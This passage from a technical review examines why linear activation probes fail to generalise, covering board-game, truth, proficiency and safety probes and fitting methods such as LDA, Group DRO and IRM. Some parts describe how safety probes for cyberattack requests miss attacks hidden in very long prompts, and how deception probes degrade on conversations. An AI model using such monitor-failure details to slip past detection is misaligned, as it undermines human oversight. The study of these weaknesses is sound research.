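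The choice of phrasings could reverse the conclusion, even though a direction found with one pair would have seemed almost perfectly reliable when checked on new tasks. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between the probe's score and model size was +0.94 with one pair and −0.82 with another that differed only in the ordinary-use phrasing. The low cosines don't prove that the models represent testing in many unrelated ways, because any two phrasings also differ in tone and vocabulary, and subtracting averages keeps those differences.

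### New places, periods and sources

Besides countries, states and boroughs, Gurnee and Tegmark held out whole periods, such as a decade, and whole types of entity, such as books. The table shows the average error for the largest Llama-2 model, where guessing gives 0.5. The "included" columns show the error on the same kinds of test items when the training data contained others like them.

| Target | Block held out | Included | Held out | Type included | Type held out |
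|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
| US places | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

Holding out a period from training did little harm, perhaps because most held-out periods lie between two that the probe was trained on. Holding out a type of creative work did more harm. Even so, the predicted dates stayed in roughly the right order, and Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that the error lay in the probe's constant term, since songs, films and books aren't spread evenly over time. If so, the direction transferred and only the constant needed refitting. Reporting a rank-based score alongside the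 error makes this kind of failure easy to spot.

The results were worse for a less precisely defined target, language learners' proficiency. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) used linear and nonlinear probes on seven text-embedding models to predict proficiency from about 6,000 essays in nine collections and seven languages. It scored the probes with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large errors most. The average score was 0.587 when the training and test essays came from the same mixture of collections, and 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training.

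The probes' lead over a baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of particular collections, such as topic and language. Recognising the collection helps a great deal in predicting an essay's level, because the mix of levels differs between collections. One Italian collection has 2 upper-intermediate or advanced essays out of 806, while one English collection has 373 out of 488.

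Some of the fall may have causes other than the probes, however. The baseline's score also fell, by about 0.11. Kappa tends to be lower when a test set covers a narrow range of levels, as several of these collections do. The labels also aren't fully comparable, because some collections use the judgement of several raters and another uses the course the student was taking. Board probes don't have this last problem, because their labels follow from the rules.

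### New styles of play

There is little direct evidence about how board probes perform under new styles of play, because researchers have mostly tested them on games from the same source as the training games. Chawla and colleagues ran the closest test, on the disc-deleting variant. The variant's board probe did much worse on sequences that were also legal in ordinary Othello. When they added a vector at layer 2 that pushed the model's activations towards the variant, the probe's accuracy at layer 5 rose from 67.1% to 77.4%. Since the probe hadn't changed, at least part of the original drop must have come from the model's activations.

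Other tests measure the model's moves, where errors may be a warning about its board representation. According to Cao and colleagues, Vafa and colleagues replaced a small fraction of the championship Othello model's moves with other legal moves, and most of the resulting games were invalid. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) had chess models play Black against several kinds of opponent. A model trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 17% of games when White also played the model's preferred legal moves. The rate rose to 67% against random legal moves, and to 97% against an opponent that picked whichever legal move made an illegal reply most likely.

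A model trained on 16 million human games showed the opposite pattern in the first two tests. It made illegal moves in 29% of games against its own preferred moves and in 11% of games against random ones. Games against a random opponent may have ended sooner, giving the model fewer chances to make an illegal move, so comparisons between styles of play need to control for game length.

Walker and Lyons did control for game length, though they trained networks to output the whole chess position rather than probing them. Performance on human games had largely levelled off by about 18 million parameters. On random games of the same lengths, architectures still differed at about 43 million parameters. High accuracy on human games can therefore hide weaknesses in tracking the board, and a probe's high accuracy could do the same.

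Illegal games are also hard to label, because the rules don't define the board after an illegal move and the researcher has to choose the labels. The activations change too, and Cao and colleagues could partly detect where an illegal move had occurred from the distances between successive activations, with an AUROC of about 0.68.

### Longer sequences

Long prompts can make a probe fail almost completely. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic linear probe, which scores each token and averages the scores, missed 13.69% of these requests in short prompts and 99.13% of those placed inside very long stretches of code.

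Averaging can cause this. Suppose an attack takes up 500 tokens that score 3 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens the average is 1, but in a prompt of 900,000 tokens it is −0.998, almost the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt.

Kramár and colleagues also tried taking the highest value of a running average over the tokens, with a linear probe trained in the same way. This missed only 1.73% of the long attacks, so the probe's direction still detected them and the earlier averaging had caused the misses. But false alarms on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.55%, since a longer prompt gives more chances for a high score.

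Board probes usually read one activation at a time, so they avoid this problem, but they can still become less accurate late in a game. In the model that Chawla and colleagues trained on ordinary Othello and the variant that flips fewer discs, probes for the variant's board became less accurate with each move on the squares where the two games' boards differed.

### New combinations

A probe may also fail on a new combination of familiar parts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem for networks in superposition, which represent more features than their activations have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap.

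For example, suppose that three features share a two-dimensional activation. Feature 1 adds (1, 0), feature 2 adds (0, 1) and feature 3 adds (−1, −1). The training data contain only features 1 and 2 together, which gives (1, 1), and features 2 and 3 together, which gives (−1, 0). The max-margin probe for feature 1 answers "present" when

2x + y > 0.5

This is right for both training cases. But features 1 and 3 together give (0, −1), which scores −1, so the probe wrongly labels feature 1 "absent". If the features can also vary in strength, no straight line separates every case with feature 1 from every case without it.

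The information is still in the activations. If at most two features are active and none can be negative, only features 1 and 3 together can produce (0, −1). Sparse coding uses this idea. For each activation, it searches for a small set of feature vectors that add up to that activation. In simulations with up to 500 features, a classifier on the results of sparse coding classified 92% of new combinations correctly, compared with 83% for a linear probe on the activations.

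But sparse coding first has to learn the feature vectors. It reached about 97% at every size when given the true vectors, but when it had to learn thousands of them, it did so badly and fell behind the linear probe. On eight ordinary text-classification tasks with the language model Gemma-2-2B, where the test data contained no deliberately new combinations, the two methods scored 95.8% and 95.6%.

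Superposition may matter less for Othello. Distinguishing three labels on each of 64 squares takes at most 128 dimensions, and the activations have 512, although the model has to represent other things too. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. Such a test would be fairly easy to build with board games, because a researcher can generate games and leave out every position where two chosen squares are both occupied.

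## What training data make probes generalise better?

A probe uses a nuisance because doing so lowers its training loss. Researchers can change the training data so that using the nuisance no longer lowers the loss, without changing the network or the fitting method. The table lists the main ways to do this and the assumption behind each.

| Method | What the researcher does | What has to be true |
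|---|---|---|
| Balancing | Gives every combination of target and nuisance equal weight | Someone has labelled the nuisance, and every combination occurs |
| Minimal pairs | Adds a copy of each example with only the target changed | The edit changes nothing else |
| Mixing domains | Trains on several sources together | The nuisance predicts the target differently in different sources |
| Wider coverage | Adds kinds of example that the data lack | The new kinds resemble what the probe will meet later |

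### Balancing target and nuisance

In the earlier two-coordinate example, target and nuisance agree in 90% of the training data. Suppose the researcher counts each disagreeing example nine times. The weighted share of agreeing examples is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.1) = 0.5

and the best weight on the nuisance coordinate h₂ becomes

½ ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0

The best rule now uses h₁ alone. On data like the original, it scores 8.9 points lower than the mixed rule because it ignores the nuisance. Someone who will only use the probe on such data has little reason to balance the training set.

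Balancing also reduces the effective amount of data. With 900 examples that agree and 100 that disagree, cutting the larger group to the size of the smaller one leaves only 200. Weighting keeps all 1,000, but a few heavily weighted examples make the fit noisier. The weighted sample is equivalent to about 360 equally weighted examples by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw².

Last-layer retraining provides good evidence for balancing. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, started with image and text classifiers that had learned to rely on nuisances. They froze each network and replaced its last layer with a logistic regression fitted to that layer's input activations, which is the same operation as fitting a linear probe. They used held-out data for the fit, keeping every example of the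 rarest combination of target and nuisance and sampling an equal number from each of the other combinations. They repeated this with ten random samples and averaged the weights.

The table shows accuracy on whichever combination each classifier handled worst.

| Dataset | Target | Nuisance | Original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
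| CelebA | Blond hair | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment | Mention of a social group | 55.6% | 70.1% |

Average accuracy fell by 0.7 to 4.9 points, the same kind of loss as in the two-coordinate example. The networks had evidently encoded the targets well enough, but their last layers had put too much weight on the nuisances.

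Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) later tested whether the balance or the retraining itself was responsible. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, they varied the balance of the training set and the retraining set separately, from 5 minority examples per 100 majority ones up to equal numbers, while keeping the amount of data fixed. Retraining tended to help only when its data were better balanced than the original training data. On MultiNLI, though, accuracy on the worst combination declined as the groups approached equal size. The retrained layers were still some way from the max-margin boundary after ten times the usual number of steps, which counts against the researchers' initial hypothesis that retraining works by finding that boundary.

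These networks had trained on the target, whereas a sequence model never receives the labels a probe will use. Balancing the probe's training data can't help if the network doesn't encode the target. Even if it does, the probe may remain sensitive to nuisances. Klein's decorrelated training data removed most of this sensitivity on average, but less where the target and nuisance directions overlapped.

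### Missing combinations and unknown nuisances

If target and nuisance always agree in the training data, there are no disagreeing examples to weight. In the two-coordinate example, h₂ alone would predict the target with 100% accuracy, and no reweighting could make h₁ more accurate than h₂. The researcher has to find or build examples where target and nuisance disagree.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found this problem in photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers pasted patches onto some malignant images and retrained the last layer on balanced data. Accuracy on malignant images rose from 64% to 86% without a patch and from 65% to 99% with one, but it fell from 94% to 78% on benign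 images without a patch.

After retraining, the classifier did better on images where both classes had patches. This may be because pasted patches look different from real ones, so that the patch still gives away the class. Le and colleagues also found that some units in the network responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one, and that retraining kept some of these units. Their evidence comes from heat maps of where each unit responds, which they caution may be inaccurate.

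Some combinations can't exist. In Spanish, *puente* ("bridge") is always masculine, so no sentence can use it as a feminine noun. In Othello, a corner can't hold a disc right after the first move. The researcher has to leave such cases out of the comparison and state the range of cases the probe covers.

An unknown nuisance is harder to deal with, because nobody can balance an attribute they haven't labelled. One workaround is to fit an ordinary classifier first and give more weight to the examples it gets wrong. In the two-coordinate example, target and nuisance disagree in only 10% of the data but in 77% of the mixed rule's errors, so extra weight on errors shifts the data towards balance. Hill and colleagues argue that this explains the success of a 2023 method by Qiu and colleagues, which weights each held-out example in proportion to

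exp(−γp)

where p is the probability the first classifier gave the correct label and γ sets how strongly to favour its mistakes. Their argument is about retrained classifiers, but the same weights would work for a probe. The main risk is that mislabelled and ambiguous examples get extra weight too.

### Minimally edited pairs

Training on paired examples can balance nuisance variables that nobody has listed. Suppose an activation is Tu + c, where T is the target (+1 or −1), u is its direction, and c is everything else about the input. If every example has a partner with the opposite target and the same c, each value of c occurs equally often with both targets. Then c cannot predict the target, and subtracting the T = −1 activation from its T = +1 partner gives exactly 2u.

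Othello has natural pairs of this kind. After C5 C4, the disc on D5 is "mine", and after C5 C6 it is "yours". The two games have the same length, the same player to move and the same first move. But their last moves differ, so a probe could learn to detect C6 instead of the state of D5. To prevent this, the data should also include positions in which a disc played on C6 does not flip D5.

In text, an edit often has to change several words. *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax* (Amini, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that changes the gender or number of a Spanish noun and then corrects the words that must agree with it. *El programador talentoso* ("the talented programmer") becomes *la programadora talentosa*. The rest of the sentence stays the same, even when the result is odd, such as a man giving birth to six babies. Such sentences break the link between a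 noun's gender and the topic of the sentence. In a sample of 100 edited sentences, a native speaker judged 73 to be grammatical.

Amini and colleagues then trained probes for gender and number on Spanish or multilingual versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. On ordinary sentences, probes on the noun's own activation were almost perfect, and gender probes on a single vector for the whole sentence scored above 90%. When the test data included edited sentences, accuracy fell in every setting, and the whole-sentence gender probes dropped to around 60%. Adding edited sentences to the training data raised accuracy considerably, but a large gap remained.

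Part of that drop may come from unequal class sizes. In the training and development data of the larger collection, 1,029 of the 1,232 nouns in the gender experiment were masculine. Always guessing "masculine" would be right 84% of the time, but only 50% once every sentence has an edited partner. A gap remains after retraining, probably because the whole-sentence vector contains less information about the noun's gender than the first score suggested, and better training data can't add information to the vector.

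### Statements and their opposites

Truth probes trained only on affirmative statements can detect word association instead of truth. If the training data also include each statement's negation, word association no longer predicts truth.

Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements and their opposites improved average accuracy on other datasets. For statements about cities, most of the gain was on negated translations, so the probe may mainly have learned to handle "not". Their number comparisons are better evidence for a more general effect, because adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones also helped on test sets with a very different structure. On the two larger Llama-2 models, probes trained on this mixture were more than 95% accurate on Spanish–English translations with every fitting method tested. Yet for the 13-billion-parameter model, directions from the same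 mixture were less effective at changing the model's answers, which surprised Marks and Tegmark.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain how affirmative training data lead a probe astray. They model the activation as

μ + t g + t p q

As before, t and p are 1 for true and affirmative statements and −1 for false and negated ones. The average for the topic is μ, g is a general truth direction, and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. In affirmative statements, p is always 1, so true and false ones differ along g + q. In negated statements they differ along g − q. If a probe uses the direction g + q, its score separates true from false negated statements in proportion to

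(g + q) · (g − q) = ‖g‖² − ‖q‖²

The probe works on negated statements only if g is longer than q. If g and q are equally long, it can't separate true negated statements from false ones, and if q is longer, it labels them backwards. If the training data has equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the q terms cancel and the average difference between true and false statements is in the direction of g.

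Bürger and colleagues tested this on LLaMA3-8B with six topics, leaving one topic out of training each time. Ordinary logistic regression trained on the balanced data was 94.5% accurate on the omitted topic, and their own classifier, which estimates g and then adjusts for polarity and length, was 93.9% accurate. So balanced data were enough here without a special fitting method. The team also took the same number of statements from each topic, because some features correlated with truth in only one topic.

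Other changes in the test data were harder for the probes. On statements joined by "and" or "or", logistic regression scored 70.2% and the classifier by Bürger and colleagues scored 75.1%. On replies from role-plays in which the model sometimes had a reason to lie, logistic regression scored 79% and their classifier 95%, but these scores cover only the 104 of 208 replies that one of the researchers judged unambiguous. The 95% figure also differs between versions of the work. Their conference abstract gives 82% for such lies, and the published abstract of *Truth is Universal* gives 94%.

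Balancing affirmative and negated statements in the training data doesn't protect a probe against changes unrelated to polarity. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, trained probes on 5,202 affirmative and negated statements and applied them to conversations. The probes worked well on short conversations that ended with the lie, but very poorly when small talk followed it. Training on short conversations didn't fix this. Ending every conversation with the same request to look for lies helped a lot, and even an unrelated request to count letters helped somewhat. So part of the problem was that the probes read activations at the end of differently worded texts.

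### Mixing domains and widening coverage

Mixing data sources can weaken the correlation between a nuisance and the target, even without nuisance labels. If the nuisance agrees with the target in 90% of one source and 10% of another, an equal mixture has 50% agreement, so the nuisance no longer helps predict the target. If the second source has 70% agreement instead, the mixture has 80%, and the best weight on h₂ in the two-coordinate example falls only from 1.10 to 0.69. Adding sources with the same correlation doesn't help. Mixing can also create a new nuisance, because if label frequencies differ between sources, a probe can use the source to predict the label. Balancing labels within each source prevents this.

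*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) studied how much data each kind of example needs, using behaviour probes on language models. The probes detected high-stakes situations, harmful replies, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Each probe trained on between 10 and 590 conversations written by language models. The tests used 14 sets of other conversations, each of a different kind. For the instruction-following probes, the kinds of failure included refusing a harmless request and contradicting a supplied document.

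Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the training set grew, and measured the half-gain size, the number of examples needed to reach half of the total improvement. The median was 22 for high-stakes situations and for harmful replies, but 164 for instructions. When the training examples were all of the same kind as the test examples, the median was 7 to 11 for every target, so the kinds themselves were about equally easy to learn.

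The difference came mainly from transfer, which Checkervarty measured by training a probe on one kind and testing it on the others. The table gives medians for real conversations, which showed the same pattern as the generated ones. The "multiple" is how many times more examples a probe needs when it is trained on the whole mixture instead of the kind it will be used on.

| Target | Kinds | Transfer AUROC | Multiple | Predicted multiple | Gain left without the tested kind |
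|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.87 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 76% |
| Following instructions | 6 | 0.59 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 51% |

The predicted multiple comes from Checkervarty's rule of thumb for K kinds with a transfer AUROC of T:

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

With perfect transfer, R is 1, because every example is as useful as one of the right kind. When T is at the chance level of 0.5, R is K, because only one example in K helps. The rule was within a factor of two of the measured value on 12 of the 14 real test sets, but on only 8 of the 13 test sets with generated conversations. Three targets are too few to show how widely it applies.

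These results refine the common advice to favour many kinds of data over many examples of each. Checkervarty reports that Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that truth probes were as accurate with 10 examples per dataset as with 800, while adding datasets kept improving them. Checkervarty also reports that Kirch and colleagues (2026) found that the effect of how researchers generate training data varies greatly by behaviour. The effect was largest for behaviours defined by the intent of a response and smaller for those visible on its surface. Kirch and colleagues also concluded that closing a gap between domains may take much more diverse training data. Including every kind of data is therefore a sensible default, and the transfer score gives some idea of how many examples of each to collect.

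### A data recipe for a board probe

Most of this evidence comes from text and images, so the following recipe for Othello is an inference. The recipe is easier to follow for board games because the rules determine every label and a researcher can generate more games of a rare kind.

1. Collect at least three sources, such as random legal games, games between human experts, and games between Othello programs. Train on random and expert games, and keep the third source for the final test.

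2. Assign each whole game to training, development or test data before picking any positions from it.

3. For each square, sort the training positions by source and by move number, in blocks of about ten moves. Within each block, give "empty", "mine" and "yours" equal total weight. Neither the source nor the stage of the game can then predict the label. Leave out blocks where one of the labels can't occur, and generate more games where a label is very rare, so that a handful of positions doesn't dominate the fit.

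4. Among occupied squares, balance the disc's current owner against the player who placed it. Otherwise the probe can do well without any information about flips.

5. Add pairs of games that are identical up to the last move, where one final move flips the disc on the chosen square and the other doesn't. Across the pairs, make sure that each final move occurs with both outcomes.

6. Train one probe on random games and test it on expert games, then do the reverse. If either probe transfers poorly, collect enough positions from both sources to train a good probe on each alone.

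7. Test the finished probe once on the source left out, next to a second probe fitted to other games from that source, which helps to explain any drop in the score.

Equal label weights also make the probe overestimate the probability of rare labels in ordinary games. A researcher can correct this without changing the directions in W by adding the logarithm of each label's usual frequency at that stage of the game to its constant in b. The researcher should also report final test accuracy separately for each label and block of moves, because an overall average would mostly reflect the common cases that the balancing was meant to offset.

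## Does the fitting method make a probe more robust?

Different fitting methods can produce different linear probes from the same activations and labels, because they use different criteria for a good fit. Most methods still reward a probe for using a nuisance, and the few that penalise this need extra labels.

### Three standard methods

Regularised logistic regression chooses the weights w and constant b that minimise

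(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for positive examples and −1 for negative ones. The first term is the cross-entropy loss for two classes, and the second is the usual penalty on large weights.

The difference of class means needs no optimisation. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average activations of the positive and negative examples, the direction is

w = μ₊ − μ₋

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) adjusts that direction using the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how activations vary around the mean of their own class:

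w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

LDA gives less weight to directions that vary a lot within each class, because they are less reliable for telling the classes apart.

The difference of means may seem robust because it has no settings to tune and can't adjust to fit individual examples. We can test this with the earlier two-coordinate example, where h₁ is a noisy copy of the target and h₂ is a nuisance N that agrees with the target in 90% of the training data. The table gives each probe's weight on N, relative to its weight on h₁, and its accuracy at three levels of agreement between N and the target.

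| Probe | Weight on N | 90% | 50% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 1.10 | 93.0% | 72.1% | 51.3% |
| Difference of means | 0.80 | 92.6% | 77.2% | 61.8% |
| Difference of means, h₂ three times larger | 7.20 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| Difference of means, standardised | 1.60 | 92.3% | 63.5% | 34.6% |
| LDA | 2.22 | 91.1% | 55.5% | 20.0% |
| h₁ alone | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

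Whether the difference of means is a good compromise depends on the units of h₂. In the original units, it loses 0.4 points on the training distribution and gains more than 10 when the correlation reverses. But if the network stores the nuisance as 3N, the gap between class means along h₂ triples, and so does the activation it multiplies. The weight on N therefore grows ninefold, so the probe simply reads the nuisance.

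Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units. In this example it also doubles the original weight on N. The original scale happened to favour the target, and the division shrinks h₁ more than h₂ because h₁ varies more.

LDA doesn't depend on units either, but it does worse here. N nearly always has the same value within each class, so h₂ has a variance of only 0.36, compared with 1 for h₁. LDA gives more weight to features that vary less within a class, so it raises the weight on h₂ from 0.80 to 0.80/0.36, or 2.22.

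The penalty in logistic regression has the same weakness as the difference of means. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches the difference of means. A very strong penalty therefore lowers the relative weight on N from 1.10 to 0.80 in the original units, but raises it to 7.20 when h₂ is three times larger. Standardising the activations changes which weights the penalty discourages, although researchers often do it to speed up fitting. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) notes that a standard fitting algorithm converges extremely slowly on raw activations.

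### When features overlap

The difference of means can also fail when the target and the nuisance are unrelated. Suppose the activation is Tu + 2Nv, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), and T and N are each 1 or −1 independently. The difference of means still points along u, so the score is

T + 1.2N

This has the wrong sign whenever T and N disagree, so the probe is right only half the time. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is perpendicular to v and gives a score of 0.8T, which always has the right sign. With a little noise added to the activations, LDA finds almost exactly this direction.

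Marks and Tegmark use this kind of overlap to argue for the difference of means, which they call a mass-mean probe. They want the direction along which a model represents truth, which isn't always the direction that best separates true statements from false ones. In the example, adding 2u to an activation with T = −1 changes T to 1 without changing N. Moving along (0.8, −0.6) changes N as well, because that vector equals 1.25u − 0.75v.

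They therefore use two versions of the probe. For new data from the training distribution, they apply the covariance correction, which makes the probe identical to LDA. For other datasets and for interventions, they use the uncorrected difference between the class means. They also prove that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as LDA. So the choice between logistic regression and LDA matters only because real data are limited or don't meet these assumptions.

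Their argument assumes that the other feature varies independently of truth. When the two are correlated, as in the table, the difference of means contains some of both.

### Comparisons on language models

Marks and Tegmark found that mass-mean probes transferred to other datasets about as well as logistic regression on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models, but less well on the 7-billion-parameter one. The methods differed much more when the probes were used to intervene on the model. The prompt contained Spanish–English translations labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled one for the model to label. The researchers shifted the activations at the end of that statement along a probe's direction. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model became as confident in a false statement as in true ones).

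| Training data | Logistic, 13B | Mass-mean, 13B | Logistic, 70B | Mass-mean, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and their negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The advantage was large on the smaller model and mostly modest on the larger one. When the researchers instead tried to make the 70-billion-parameter model treat true statements as false, neither method was consistently better.

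Part of the mass-mean probe's advantage may come from the size of its shift. Every direction was scaled so that the shift would move the average false statement to the average true statement's score on that probe. For the mass-mean probe, this shift is the whole vector between the two averages. For any other probe, it is only the part of that vector along the probe's direction, so a direction 60 degrees from the vector gets a shift half as long. Comparing the probes with shifts of equal length would show how much this matters.

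The probes in the last row learned to tell likely text from unlikely text, and they classified truth poorly on many datasets. The mass-mean direction still changed the model's answers substantially. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because true translations also tend to be likely text. A strong effect on the output therefore doesn't establish that a direction represents truth.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes detected deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They read either the last relevant token or an average over all the relevant tokens. Bajwa and Poesio also tried a logistic probe that learned how much weight to give each token.

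On data unlike the training data, logistic regression with averaging detected deception best, with an AUROC of 0.722 compared with 0.696 for the best mass-mean probe. It also detected high-stakes situations best, at 0.774 compared with 0.737. A mass-mean probe on the last token detected sycophancy best, at 0.879. The choice of tokens often mattered more than the fitting method. For example, both methods fell to about 0.69 on high-stakes situations when they used only the last token.

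For deception and high-stakes situations, mass-mean directions had the largest effect on the model's own yes-or-no judgement of a text. With the largest shift on unfamiliar high-stakes data, their effect was 1.34, compared with 0.32 for ordinary logistic regression. For sycophancy, the probe with learned token weights had the largest effect. But Bajwa and Poesio didn't test interventions with the last-token mass-mean direction, which came from the best sycophancy detector, so the different result for sycophancy may reflect the choice of tokens. They also used mass-mean probes to choose layers, which gives that method a slight advantage.

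In a study of medical questions, the difference of means worked better as a detector than logistic regression. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*) trained probes on textbook-style questions to tell correct answers from wrong ones, then tested them on the same kind of material in other styles. Averaged over four language models, AUROC fell by 0.095 with logistic regression and 0.075 with the difference of means. On abbreviated clinical notes, the hardest style, the difference of means had an AUROC 0.070 higher than logistic regression.

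Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty made logistic regression rely too heavily on the textbook style. The opposite seems more likely, since a stronger penalty would have moved the probe towards the difference of means. Repeating the test with several penalties would settle this. The method had a small effect compared with the data. Logistic regression lost 0.21 when the researchers moved to questions from a different medical exam.

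Comparing the weights of two probes can exaggerate how much their methods disagree. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, use a cosine that takes the covariance Σ of the test activations into account:

wₐᵀΣwᵦ / √((wₐᵀΣwₐ)(wᵦᵀΣwᵦ))

The correlation between two probes' scores on the test data accounted for 98% of the variation in how well truth probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine similarity.

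### Optimising for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, changes what the probe minimises. The researcher sorts the training data into groups, typically one for each combination of target and nuisance. If L_g is the average loss in group g, the method minimises

max_g L_g(w, b)

In the two-coordinate example, any positive weight on N lowers the loss on examples where N agrees with the target and raises it on those where N disagrees. A negative weight does the reverse. The worst group's loss is therefore lowest when the weight is zero and the probe uses only h₁.

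Balancing the data has the same result here, but the methods differ when some groups are harder than others. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), the version of Group DRO that Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2020 gives more weight to groups with higher past losses. Harder groups therefore get more than an equal share of the weight.

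Minimizing the worst-group loss can backfire if a group is hard because its labels are bad. Suppose each group is a data source, and the labels in one source are coin flips. For that source, any predicted probability other than 0.5 pushes the expected loss above ln 2, or about 0.69. If its activations cover the same range as those from the other sources, the probe with the lowest worst-group loss outputs 0.5 for every input.

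Small groups cause a different problem, because a probe can memorise the few examples where the nuisance is wrong, and then even the worst group has almost no training loss. Sagawa and colleagues countered this with strong regularisation and early stopping. They also added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size. With C = 1, a group of 100 examples gets an extra 0.10 and a group of 900 gets 0.03, so the method puts more weight on the smaller group.

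Most of the evidence for Group DRO comes from classifiers trained on images or text. The reproducibility study notes that Group DRO substantially improved worst-group accuracy when the true group labels were available. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) reports that the presence of spurious concepts was less strongly related to a classifier's loss after Group DRO than after ordinary training. *UNMASK* (2026) describes variants for cases without nuisance labels, which infer the groups from a model's errors.

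### Optimising for every environment

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, uses environments instead of nuisance labels. An environment is a part of the data, such as one source, where the nuisance may predict the target more or less well than elsewhere. IRM looks for a readout that is optimal in every environment at once. The exact problem is too hard to solve directly, so researchers usually minimise

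Σₑ [Rₑ(f) + λ(dRₑ(s · f)/ds at s = 1)²]

Here f(h) = w · h + b is the probe's score, Rₑ is its average loss in environment e, and s multiplies every score. If making the probe more or less confident would lower its loss in some environment, the derivative isn't zero and the training objective penalizes the probe.

Suppose the nuisance N agrees with the target in 90% of examples from one source and 70% from another. The ideal score is 2h₁ + 2.20N in the first source and 2h₁ + 0.85N in the second, so any fixed weight on N is wrong for at least one of them. The score 2h₁ has the right level of confidence in both, so its penalty is zero. With unlimited data and a strong enough penalty, IRM uses only h₁, while ordinary training on the pooled sources would still use N.

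IRM can't detect a nuisance that predicts the target equally well in every environment. If the nuisance agrees with the target 90% of the time in both sources, the mixed rule is optimal in both and has no penalty. IRM can also fail when the target's frequency differs between environments. If 80% of examples are positive in one source and 50% in another, the ideal score has an extra constant of ln 4 in the first, so no single probe is optimal in both. Someone who uses stages of an Othello game as environments would therefore need to balance the labels within each stage first.

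*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on a linear classifier that read DistilBERT's frozen activations. This is very close to probing, although DistilBERT was trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one, and the classifier predicted properties of texts. In one experiment, the researchers inserted a word that matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, the word always pointed to the wrong label. When the task was to predict whether book reviews were helpful, ordinary training scored 11.7% on this test data and IRM scored 67.2%. On data like the training data, IRM scored 5.6 points lower than ordinary training.

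IRM did better in all nine combinations of three datasets and three kinds of spurious correlation, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. It also helped with a naturally occurring correlation between gender and profession in biographies. With that correlation reversed, IRM raised average accuracy on ten pairs of professions from 43.4% to 78.8%. For attorneys and paralegals, though, accuracy reached only 47.1%, so the classifier still relied heavily on gender.

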